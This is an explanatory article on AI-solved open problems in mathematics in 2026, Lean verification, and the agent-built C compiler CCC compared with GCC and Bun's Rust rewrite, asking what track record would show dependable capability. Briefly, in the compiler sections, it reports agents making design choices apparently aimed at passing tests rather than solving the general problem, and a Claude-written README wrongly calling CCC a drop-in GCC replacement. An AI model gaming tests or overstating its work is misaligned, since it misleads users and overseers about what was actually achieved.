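# AI-solved mathematics problems: lasting results or one-off demonstrations, and what track record would decide

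## What an AI-solved problem is, and what "production-ready" could mean

In 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) systems solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. An open problem is a precisely stated question with no known published answer when the attempt begins. Some of these problems had interested only a handful of specialists. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the prime numbers, was at the other extreme. The number theorist Levent Alpöge proved it in November, working with Claude, a model made by his employer, the AI company Anthropic.

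Some observers see these successes as evidence of a dependable capability, while others see them as successes selected from a larger number of attempts. Some compare them with the C compiler that AI agents wrote in February 2026, which worked but did not replace the established compiler, GCC. Software engineers call something "production-ready" when others can rely on it without its makers' help. The term can describe a result, such as a theorem with its proof, or the system that produced it, and much of the disagreement comes from people switching between these two meanings.

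### Proofs, counterexamples and difficulty

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect to be true but have not proved. A proof derives the statement step by step from axioms and earlier theorems. A single counterexample, meaning a case in which the statement fails, disproves it.

A counterexample disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches volume near each point, is the same nonzero constant everywhere. Alpöge, using the model Claude Fable 5, found a map in three variables that meets this condition but sends different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. A reader can check this by computing one determinant and evaluating the map at those points, and the result holds regardless of how the map was found. The counterexample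 also disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension, though Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, adds that experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

Proofs are more common than disproofs. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) identified mathematics preprints from March to August 2026 whose authors disclosed a substantive use of AI. These papers contained 717 records of named open problems. The authors reported 329 as proved and 181 as disproved; most of the rest were still open or only partly resolved. A language model assigned the labels from the authors' own descriptions, so the figures measure what authors reported, without confirmation by referees.

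Of the problems for which the papers gave a year, more than a quarter dated from before 2000, but age is a poor guide to difficulty. A question can stay open for forty years because it is hard or because few people tried it. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Ernest Ryu of UCLA recalled taking up a 1983 question about whether a widely used optimization method of Yurii Nesterov's always settles on the best value. ChatGPT kept giving Ryu wrong proofs that contained useful steps. Ryu fed the correct parts back to it, and had a simplified version after about twelve hours of work and the full proof a few days later. By Ryu's account, it was a good result that perhaps ten people had been waiting for.

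The problems that Paul Erdős left behind vary even more. AI systems solved several of them in January 2026, and mathematicians generally regarded these as among the easier ones. One, number 397, turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test. If the literature a model trained on already contains a solution, or most of one, the model may be recalling an answer rather than finding one, a problem known as contamination. The Riemann hypothesis is much harder, and generations of strong mathematicians have failed to prove it. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that it attracts claimed proofs every year, almost all of them wrong.

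### Lean and the formal statement

Referees normally check a proof by reading it. A proof assistant is software that checks the proof instead. The one mathematicians use most is Lean, a programming language that Leo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013. Authors write Lean proofs in enough detail for the software to check every step. Most Lean proofs rely on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems that new proofs can cite. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts Mathlib's size at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

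The kernel, a small part of Lean that users have to trust, does the final checking. Because trusting a single program is risky, Lean's developers recommend also running important proofs through several independently written checkers, as *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains.

Fermat's Last Theorem, a conjecture for more than three centuries before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, makes a convenient example. It says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is 3 or more. In Lean one can write it like this:

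`∀ a b c n : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → c > 0 → n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

This line means that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if a, b and c are positive and n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. It is the formal statement, the version of the problem written in Lean, and a checked proof establishes exactly this statement. The proof is separate code and can be far longer. Anthropic's system needed 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. Nobody has to read those lines to believe the theorem, provided that the kernel accepts them and the formal statement is right.

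It is easy to get the formal statement wrong. Without the three conditions that a, b and c are positive, it still looks like Fermat's theorem and still compiles, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. The example comes from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean. A formal statement that differs in meaning from the original problem is called a misformalization. This one would be noticed quickly, since no proof of it could pass the kernel. A misformalization that is true but easier than the intended problem is worse, because a proof of it can pass.

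So the kernel checks the proof, but the reader still has to check the statement. How much work that is depends on the problem. Mathlib already had a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. For the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, Mathlib still lacks some of the necessary definitions, and Xena describes a draft statement that relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

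### Models, harnesses and attempts

A model is a trained network that takes text as input and continues it. To work on a research problem, it needs a harness, which consists of the tools, instructions and control loop around it. When the model outputs a request for a literature search, for example, the harness runs the search and adds the result to the model's next input. An agent is a model together with a harness.

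The harness can make the difference between failure and success. Liu reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave an incomplete answer to a combinatorics question at the strongest setting of its ordinary interface, but found a counterexample in just under five hours inside Rethlas, a harness built for mathematical research. Liu works on these harnesses and chose the examples, so this is an illustration, not a measured average. Still, it is a reason to be careful about saying "the model solved it".

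An attempt is one run of a system on one problem under a stated limit of money or time. These limits vary widely. According to *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI reported an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result for most of the results it released in October. A month earlier, the company had run about 10,000 agents at once on a single problem.

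### The results of 2026

The table follows the chronology in Liu and leaves out many results of the same months.

| Date in 2026 | Problem | System | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Several minor Erdős problems | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, with Harmonic's Aristotle for the Lean versions | Proofs, some of them of facts already in the literature |
| May | Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Internal OpenAI model | A disproof, which nine mathematicians verified and explained |
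| July | Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions | Claude Fable 5, with Alpöge | An explicit counterexample |
| 1 August | Ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science | OpenAI's Astra, then unreleased | Results with Lean certificates for all ten |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force | Internal OpenAI model | A proof that solutions can break down, with Lean code |
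| October | About 4,000 problems attempted | Internal OpenAI model | 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Claude, with Alpöge | A Lean proof of about 17 million lines |

The May result was the first on this list that many mathematicians thought worthy of a top journal. It concerns how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows barely faster than $n$, meaning that for every $\varepsilon > 0$, it stays below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough. OpenAI's model used algebraic number theory to construct arrangements that exceed this bound. The October release was instead a large batch of manuscripts. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three of them over a sign error and revised fourteen others.

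The September result has the most complicated standing. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize for settling whether smooth solutions in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI proved that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented this as a solution to the prize problem. Charles Fefferman's official problem description for the institute accepts a breakdown under a smooth force as an answer. Liu still does not count this version as the real problem, arguing that the version without a force is harder and more interesting.

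The Clay Mathematics Institute has, if anything, become more reserved. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days after the release, called the problem "apparently" settled. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, referred to "claims" of a settlement. The institute defended its unhurried evaluation and announced no award. By then, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had also posted a proof for the version without a force, on 20 November, with some 600,000 lines of Lean, though they had not released the numerical part of the argument when Liu wrote.

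### Three claims that run together

Someone who calls AI mathematics production-ready, or denies it, may have any of these in mind:

1. This theorem is true and usable.
2. This system can do it again.
3. This ability extends to other work.

A proof can be verified before other mathematicians can readily use its method. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified Alpöge's proof a day after its release. Every theorem that mathematicians had proved by assuming the Riemann hypothesis now holds without that assumption, so the result is already usable. But a number theorist who hopes to adapt the proof to a new problem does not have much to go on yet. Alpöge published code and a four-page note instead of a paper, and other people are still working out the argument. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026),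 a 265-page draft guide, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered statements and proves none of them outright.

Showing that a system can repeat a success requires a track record, meaning the results of all its attempts, including failures, on a set of tasks fixed in advance. The success rate is then the number of problems solved divided by the number attempted, under stated conditions. Without such a record, a reported success is a demonstration, which shows that a system did something once under conditions its makers chose. In the spring, the mathematician Terence Tao described the results at that time to Quanta Magazine as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". The results have become far more impressive since then, but an impressive result doesn't show how many other attempts failed.

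The claim about other work is the broadest. Liu divides mathematical research into discovery, problem solving, verification, understanding, communication and application, and most of the 2026 headlines are about problem solving. Liu thinks it is unclear whether skill in one area of mathematics carries over to another, but expects the techniques to carry over to long tasks in software engineering and theoretical physics. Both opinions are reasonable, but a list of theorems isn't enough to establish either.

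The evidence for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem is good because anyone with a suitable computer can rebuild the proof's about 230,000 lines of Lean and check them without trusting OpenAI. Critics have questioned whether the formal statement captures the intended problem, but they can settle that by reading the statement.

There is much less evidence about the system. Its agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), using a model that outsiders cannot run. As Jiang and colleagues observe, these figures don't include a denominator, meaning the number of attempts. The Lean proof would be just as valid if the same agents had failed on nine other famous problems, or if they failed on this one when OpenAI ran them again. One success on a question that had been open for roughly 90 years does show that the system's chances were above zero,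 which is more than most people would have granted a year earlier. But a mathematician with a different problem can't infer from it whether to expect an answer one time in two or one time in a thousand.

The Navier–Stokes problem had an exact question, and software could check the answer. Success there is weak evidence of how well AI would do work that has neither, such as choosing which question to study or maintaining a large program for years.

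## The AI-built C compiler that did not replace GCC

A C compiler translates software written in C, including the kernel of the Linux operating system, into instructions that a processor can carry out, and somebody has to maintain it for years. In February 2026, AI agents at Anthropic wrote one with very little human help. It could build Linux, but programmers went on using the compilers they already had, which is why it comes up in arguments about AI mathematics.

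### What a compiler does and why people trust GCC

Turning C source code into a running program takes four steps. A preprocessor expands the source text and pulls in shared files called headers. The compiler proper translates the result into assembly language, a readable form of machine code. An assembler converts that into binary code, and a linker joins the pieces into one program. Programmers often call the whole chain "the compiler".

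GCC, the GNU Compiler Collection, has been in development since 1987. Thousands of people have contributed to it, according to *CCC vs GCC* (2026), a blog post that benchmarks the AI-written compiler against GCC. GCC supports dozens of processor architectures and has hundreds of optimization passes, steps that rewrite a program to make it faster or smaller without changing what it does.

The worst thing a compiler can do is miscompile, or silently turn a correct program into machine code that does something else. GCC has done this many times. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that tests compilers on randomly generated C programs, a method called fuzzing. In three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes produced wrong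 code from valid input. RISE, a Linux Foundation project for RISC-V processors, now fuzzes GCC continuously.

Nobody has proved GCC correct. Programmers trust it because many people have compiled a great many programs with it, and its maintainers have spent decades fixing its bugs.

### How sixteen agents wrote a compiler

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted to find the limits of what the company's models could do. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published on 5 February 2026, describes how he had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write an optimizing C compiler from scratch in the programming language Rust. The compiler had to be able to build Linux. Carlini specified parts of the design but not how to implement them, and the agents had no internet access.

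Each agent worked on its own copy of the code in an isolated environment. It chose a task and claimed it by writing a small text file to a shared folder, which kept other agents from taking the same one. It then made its changes, merged them with the other agents' work and deleted the file. After that, the harness started a fresh session, which had no memory of the last one and relied on notes in the repository. No agent was in charge, but Carlini gave some of them standing jobs, such as merging duplicate code or writing documentation.

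The agents went through nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks, reading 2 billion tokens and writing 140 million. The work cost just under $20,000 and produced about 100,000 lines of Rust.

Carlini worked mostly on the agents' environment, especially the tests, and warned that the model would solve the wrong problem unless the tests were nearly perfect. A calculation in Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), by a writer of industrial compilers, helps explain why testing mattered so much. The compiler has 351 source files. If each file had an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be $0.99^{351}$, or about 2.9%. At 90% per file, it would be practically zero. Real errors are not independent, so the numbers are only illustrative, but a program of this size has little chance of being right without repeated testing and correction.

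At first the agents worked through existing compiler test suites, which contain hundreds of tests, so each agent could take a different failing one. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source project, such as the database SQLite. Near the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini then added an automatic check on every change and stricter rules against breaking existing code.

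The Linux kernel caused a different problem. Compiling it is one huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini used GCC as a reference. A new test harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it failed, the harness recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow the search. This let different agents work on different bugs. They also had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

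The AI-built compiler was therefore developed using GCC, its competitor, which supplied a working version of every file to compare against. Nobody working on an open mathematics problem has such a reference.

### What the compiler could and could not do

The compiler is called CCC, short for Claude's C Compiler. By Carlini's account, it could build a bootable Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiled the databases PostgreSQL and Redis, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture tests".

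Some specialists were impressed. In modeless's Hacker News thread *We tasked Opus 4.6 using agent teams to build a C Compiler*, one commenter had spent nearly a decade at Google getting Clang, GCC's main open-source rival, to build Linux. The commenter called CCC "a really cool project" and said the next milestone was correct output, but added that correctness was still an open question even for production compilers.

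Carlini openly described the compiler's limits. The table compares them with the later README (the introductory document in Anthropic's *CCC* repository) as it stood by April.

| Limit that Carlini listed in February | Later README |
|---|---|
| CCC relied on GCC for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86, because its own version was too large | GCC remained an option for this code |
| Its assembler and linker were unfinished and buggy, so the demonstration used GCC's | Its own assembler and linker were the default |
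| It built many projects, but not all | It had built more than 150 others besides the main list |
| Its output ran slower than GCC's with all optimization turned off | Every optimization setting still ran the same passes |
| Its Rust code fell well short of an expert's | No change reported |

The clearest improvement was the assembler and linker. With these, according to the README, CCC could compile PostgreSQL without outside tools, and the database then passed all 237 of its regression tests. The README also listed new limits. C programmers can mark a variable as "atomic" to protect it when parts of a program running at the same time share it. CCC accepted the mark but ignored it, so a program could compile without errors and then run incorrectly.

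Claude wrote all of the README except one paragraph, so its claims need some caution. In that paragraph, a human warned that the documentation might contain false claims and that nobody had checked that the code was correct, and advised people not to use the code. Further down, Claude's text described CCC as a drop-in replacement for GCC, which Carlini's post had denied.

### What outsiders found

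Within hours of the release, a user reported that CCC could not compile the README's example, "hello world", the program that beginners write first. On a fresh installation of Fedora or Ubuntu, two common versions of Linux, CCC failed to find two standard headers because it did not search the right directories. *CCC vs GCC* records 288 thumbs-up reactions to the complaint and more than 200 comments, many of them jokes. CCC had passed 99% of its tests and still had this small bug, which almost any new user would have encountered.

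*CCC vs GCC* also reports a more thorough test, run three days after Carlini's post. CCC compiled all 2,844 C files in the tested Linux configuration without errors. Linking then failed with about 40,784 errors, because CCC had produced faulty entries for two kinds of table that the kernel uses. This does not necessarily contradict Carlini, because the demonstration had used GCC's assembler and linker, while the benchmark apparently relied on CCC's new assembler for the C files.

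SQLite gave the right answers when compiled with CCC but ran extremely slowly. A set of 42 database operations took 10.3 seconds with SQLite compiled by GCC with optimization off, and 2 hours and 6 minutes with SQLite compiled by CCC, the widely repeated figure of 737 times slower. Turning on CCC's optimization options made no difference, because CCC produced a byte-for-byte identical file.

The 737-fold slowdown is real, but it comes almost entirely from one query, which took 7,432 seconds instead of 0.047. The other 41 operations together took about a minute and a half of processor time, roughly nine times as long as with GCC. The blog post attributes the slowdown to CCC's poor use of registers, the processor's small, fast storage slots, compounded over a billion repetitions. But if each step is slower by a fixed factor, the whole query is slower by that same factor, however many steps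 it takes. The post estimates that each step was about four times slower, with perhaps another factor of three for memory delays, which would turn 0.047 seconds into about half a second. More likely, the program was taking vastly more steps on that query, perhaps because of a hidden miscompilation that changed its method but not its answer. In that case, the benchmark result reflects a correctness problem that was reported as a speed problem.

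Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the Clang compiler built on it, reviewed the source code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He called CCC a "competent textbook implementation" and real progress, because the agents had kept a large design coherent across many parts. He also found several choices that seemed aimed at passing tests instead of solving the general problem, and concluded that CCC would not work well far beyond its test suite.

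The review in Shape of Code found gaps of this sort. CCC handled many obscure parts of the language, but failed to reject many programs that the C standard requires a compiler to reject, such as ones that do arithmetic on whole data structures. The reviewer's explanation is that the code used for training compiles, so it contains few such errors to learn from. The agents also wrote an optimization that avoids computing the same expression twice, but the machine code showed no sign of it in the reviewer's few tests.

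### Fuzzing, repairs and later use

John Regehr, a computer scientist whose research group produced the fuzzing tools Csmith and YARPGen, systematically fuzzed the compiler. Regehr (2026) started from a report on the project's GitHub page, in which CCC had miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr ran YARPGen until it found a failure, reduced the failing program to a few lines, asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to fix the bug, and then repeated the process.

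After 11 fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen tests and another 200,000 or so Csmith tests found no miscompilation. When $n$ independent tests produce no failure, the true failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For each tool, this gives an upper bound of roughly 1 in 67,000. The failure rate for Csmith was about 1 in 7 at the start.

These numbers count against Lattner's prediction, at least in part. As Regehr pointed out, a small set of repairs was enough, which would not have been true if the agents had specialized the compiler too heavily for its original tests. But the guarantee covers only the kinds of programs that these two tools generate. The tools produce valid programs, for example, so they could not reveal that CCC accepts invalid ones.

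Regehr was much less impressed with the bugs. Many came from confusing signed and unsigned numbers. The same 32 bits can represent 3,357,492,005 or −937,475,291, depending on which kind the program has declared, and CCC sometimes treated one kind as the other. Regehr could not recall finding such a basic bug in GCC, where fuzzing mostly turns up faults in complicated optimizations. Regehr concluded that CCC was more sophisticated than a student project, but not even a useful prototype to people who work on production compilers.

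At least one developer, levkropp, carried the work further. *LCCC* describes a fork (a separately developed copy) with a new method of assigning registers and many added optimizations. On most of the developer's own small benchmarks, its output ran at close to the speed of GCC's optimized output. After fixes for more than 36 correctness bugs, it compiled SQLite, and the database's core operations ran correctly. Some known bugs remained, and the instructions still included pointing the compiler to GCC's headers, a workaround for the "hello world" problem. The stated goal was to make compiled programs fast enough for real use, not to beat GCC. There is no sign that anyone relies on either version in production.

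Carlini's method spread further than the compiler did. Scott Chacon, a co-founder of GitHub, used it to rebuild Git, the program that most software teams use to track changes to their code. Agents worked on the new version on and off for several months. In June, Chacon (2026) reported in *Grit* that it passed over 99% of Git's more than 42,000 tests, with some parts left out on purpose. Chacon also warned that it was slow and might corrupt data, and wrote that "nobody has used this for anything real yet."

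### An AI-written program that did enter production

Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner first wrote it in the language Zig, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Memory errors kept causing crashes, and Rust's compiler can catch many such errors before a program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May. A pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 did much of the work.

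Sumner and Claude began with about three hours of discussion, which produced a guide to translating each common pattern. Claude then translated three files as a trial before moving on to all 1,448. One instance of Claude wrote each translation, and two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the changed code and were told to look for reasons it was wrong. Bun's existing tests, which make about a million individual checks, were written in TypeScript, so they also worked on the new version. Sumner watched the process for most of the 11 days and changed the instructions when the agents went wrong. At Anthropic's list prices, the work would have cost about $165,000.

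Heise's *AI Porting* reports that on 5 May, while the work was still under way, Sumner told critics there was a very high chance the code would be thrown away. Nine days later it became the main version of Bun. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code started using it on 17 June, and Willison (2026) independently confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in the program Anthropic ships. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced a stable public release on 20 August, with fixes for more than 2,900 issues. Maintenance has continued, and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) listed another 166 fixed issues on 10 October.

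Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, complained of a series of missed release dates and more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision. In one month, Bun's bot made about 15,800 commits (recorded changes to the code) and Sumner made 790, so it is fair to ask whether anybody still understands the whole program. The move could still be fairly painless for users. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese developer's account of upgrading two small tools, reports that four things broke, all fixable without changing the programs' logic.

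Bun's new code is about ten times the size of CCC. People run it without its makers' help, so the program is production-ready. But unlike CCC, it replaced its own earlier version, so it inherited a design, a maintenance team and millions of users who didn't have to be persuaded to switch. Bun is good evidence that agents can translate a large working program under close supervision, but much weaker evidence that they can write a new one that wins users from an established rival.

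### Where the comparison with mathematics holds

CCC failed to replace GCC for reasons that mostly don't apply to a theorem. One is competition. GCC is free and its output is faster, so even a perfectly correct CCC would have given most programmers no reason to switch. The Riemann hypothesis had no earlier proof to compete with. An enormous proof that nobody enjoys reading is still much better than no proof. (The nearest mathematical parallel to CCC is OpenAI's faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, because engineers already have a good one.)

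A compiler also has to handle programs that its developers have never seen. CCC passed 99% of GCC's torture tests but still miscompiled 14 of 101 random programs, because a test suite only samples what users might write. A theorem covers every case, so no future choice of numbers can make Fermat's Last Theorem fail. The closest equivalent to a gap in the tests is a misformalization, and Carlini's warning about tests applies to it too. But a reader can look for that mistake in one statement, while users can keep finding new bugs in a compiler for decades.

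A compiler also needs maintenance, because processors and operating systems change and users report bugs. Lattner thought it was an open question who would maintain all the software that AI can now write. A proved theorem stays proved without maintenance, although its Lean code may stop working with a later version of Mathlib unless somebody updates it.

CompCert, a C compiler, lies between the two cases. It comes with a machine-checked proof that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the Csmith team as saying they spent about six years of processor time trying, and failing, to make CompCert produce wrong code. So a proof can remove most of the worry about new inputs, even for a compiler. It doesn't remove the other two problems, and most programmers still use GCC or Clang.

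The comparison also undersells the mathematics, because Claude had working C compilers to learn from, including GCC and LLVM. Lattner saw "nothing novel" in CCC. Shape of Code found no matches elsewhere for a selection of CCC's comments, so the agents probably didn't copy whole files, but they were still following a well-documented design. In mathematics, that much help from the training data would count as contamination, although a new proof may also combine familiar methods.

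The comparison is much more useful for the systems that find the proofs. Like a compiler, such a system gets a new input with each new problem. It competes with mathematicians working with or without other AI tools, and it needs upkeep because companies replace their models and change the harnesses around them. A mathematician deciding whether to rely on it needs to know whether it will work on their problem, as does a programmer considering CCC.

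Carlini's experiment leaves that question open for compilers too, because it is one reported success on one project, with no count of other runs that might have failed. In the Hacker News thread, one commenter objected that a customer could spend $20,000 and find out only at the end that they had nothing to show for it. Another replied that a team testing as it goes would notice trouble much earlier. The reply is convincing for a compiler, because the share of tests passed roughly measures progress. Mathematicians often have no such measure, because the one step missing from a proof may take a day or may be as hard as the original problem.

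Still, CCC's limits aren't good evidence of lasting limits of AI. Carlini had given the same project to earlier models in the Claude 4 series. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and the next version, Opus 4.6, produced one that could build Linux. The series is short, and Carlini didn't report how many attempts each model had or whether the harness stayed the same. But because it includes the failures on broadly the same task, it is better evidence of where the systems were heading than the Linux result alone.

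## Three views of the solved problems

AI companies announced most of their 2026 mathematical results without a record of failures like the one Carlini gave for compilers, and observers have drawn three conclusions. Some think the results are selected successes, which don't show how dependable the systems are. Others reply that the theorems are true and that there are now enough hard ones to form a track record on their own. A third group accepts the theorems but considers a proof unfinished until people understand it.

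One person can hold more than one of these views. Tao complains that successes are reported selectively and also that nobody can explain some of the proofs. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, expects AI to surpass people at mathematics soon and worries about what will happen to human understanding then.

### Successes without a count of failures

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) is the written version of Tao's July public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, the field's main conference. It turns the claim that AI can do research mathematics into a template: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. The strength of the claim depends on what replaces each "some". It is now beyond dispute if it means that one tool,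 at any price, can solve one problem, but it would change the whole profession if it meant that a tool anyone can buy could solve most problems for a hundred dollars. A list of solved problems doesn't show which version is true.

Tao then packed four complaints about the public evidence into one sentence. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, numbered them and added a fifth. Tom Adamczewski works at the research group Epoch AI, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, runs the website that collects Erdős's problems. Their list runs as follows:

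1. Reporting bias: developers announce successes and not failures, so nobody knows how many problems the systems tried.
2. Costs: developers often don't disclose how many attempts a result took, or how much computing.
3. Human guidance: mathematicians may have steered the search with prompts that they haven't published.
4. Contamination: some or all of a solution may already have been in the literature.
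5. Comparison: nobody systematically runs different models on the same problems.

Reporting bias matters because the number of solutions a system produces, about $pN$, depends on both the share $p$ of problems it solves and the number $N$ it tries. Ten announced solutions could come from a system that solves one problem in ten and tried a hundred, or from one that solves one in a thousand and tried ten thousand. When OpenAI released its ten results in August, its researcher Noam Brown said that the company had also tried other major problems without success. thezvi quotes this remark in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, along with Brown's comment that OpenAI hadn't spent much on each problem. Brown's remark was more candid than most announcements, but it didn't include how many problems OpenAI had tried.

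Undisclosed attempts cause similar trouble for a single problem, because readers can't tell from the announcement whether the proof came on the first run or the hundredth. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

Human guidance is harder to measure, because we don't know how far someone without Alpöge's training would have got with the same model. Adamczewski and Bloom treat contamination as a matter of degree, ranging from reproducing a published solution to recombining known techniques in a way that would count as ordinary research if a person did it. Experts may need a lot of time to place a proof on this scale, since even a famous problem can be solved by a small change to an old method that everybody had missed.

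The fifth complaint differs from the others because a lack of comparisons hides when an ability first appeared, but doesn't make the systems look better than they are. The model from March might have been able to solve a problem that a later model solved in October, had anyone tried. If so, some of the autumn's surge reflects more attempts rather than more ability.

Adamczewski and Bloom's remedy was to choose 68 hard open problems in advance, give every model the same budget and report every result. The best of the five models they tested solved 3% of the problems. This is a lower rate than readers of the headlines might expect, but the models had to write their proofs in Lean, which can be harder than finding the argument.

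All five complaints concern the evidence. They don't show that the systems are weak, and Tao didn't say they were. He asked readers to assume, for the sake of argument, that AI would soon handle a reasonable share of research tasks. AI had done rather well in First Proof, the one controlled test he described. On seven of its ten unpublished research problems, at least one of four systems earned a passing grade from expert referees.

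Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, made a sharper version of the complaint on 7 October, the day after OpenAI released its 372 families of results. OpenAI had described its method in a few lines, referring to an unreleased model and the "same procedure". In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) objected that such a report would never pass peer review. Readers knew nothing about the model's architecture, training or failure rate. They couldn't tell whether it had written each proof in one go, with Lean checking it at the end, or had made repeated attempts, checking each with Lean until one passed.

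Some of that missing information is now available. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) compares the 372 results with the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI had posed to the model, so a success rate can be calculated, though only from OpenAI's own count. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company also said that a single agent had produced almost every result from a single prompt. If so, people chose the problems and wrote the prompts but did not steer the model during the work. But OpenAI published the prompts and a condensed summary of the model's attempts for only ten results. Marcus's complaint about the failure rate is now much weaker, but his complaint about the method still stands.

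### Whether the ability extends beyond checkable problems

Marcus also worried that the October results might come from a clever use of Lean and synthetic data (software-generated training examples) "with no generality whatsoever", rather than being a real step toward artificial general intelligence. A full list of failures would not remove this worry.

The worry is reasonable because software can check proofs automatically, and there is no comparable way to check a plan for running a hospital. A model can produce thousands of candidate proofs, and the proof checker Lean can mark each one right or wrong without a human reading any of them. Developers can use those marks to decide which candidates to keep during a search and to train the next model.

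Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But when they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Kapoor and colleagues call these first results and plan to repeat the test as models improve.

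On this account, the solved problems are expected, and another hundred theorems wouldn't narrow the gap, however hard they were. The position is therefore hard to argue against with theorems alone, but it could still be refuted if the next batch of agent-written papers is good.

The best reply comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, starts by conceding a great deal. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, Patel says, but it can't do the job of his video editor, and current AI is worse than people at almost everything. Patel's argument is that the narrowness will cure itself:

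1. AI improves fastest where software can measure success.
2. AI research has such measures. One is how well a model predicts text it has never seen, another is how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and a third is how many open mathematics problems it solves.
3. So AI should become very good at AI research.
4. Advances in AI research tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's models, to improve translation, and it turned out to work for other text and for images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding.

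If all four steps hold, skill at number theory only has to carry over to building better models, so it hardly matters whether it also carries over to video editing.

The second step is the weak one. The critic Cindy Wu objected that choosing a measure that a system can't game is most of the work. Patel answered with a study, done with the Princeton student Jerry Han, of how models' basic training improved between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better architectures did. The data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic examples, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. But the study describes what human researchers achieved. The papers that reviewers rejected are more direct evidence of what agents can do, though they come from an early test.

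Kapoor's group and Patel therefore describe the present in much the same way but disagree about what happens next, and the solved problems can't show which view is right.

### A theorem needs proving only once

Some people judge the results by the mathematics rather than by the system that produced it. For them, the Jacobian counterexample is a lasting result however many attempts failed first, because nobody has to find it again.

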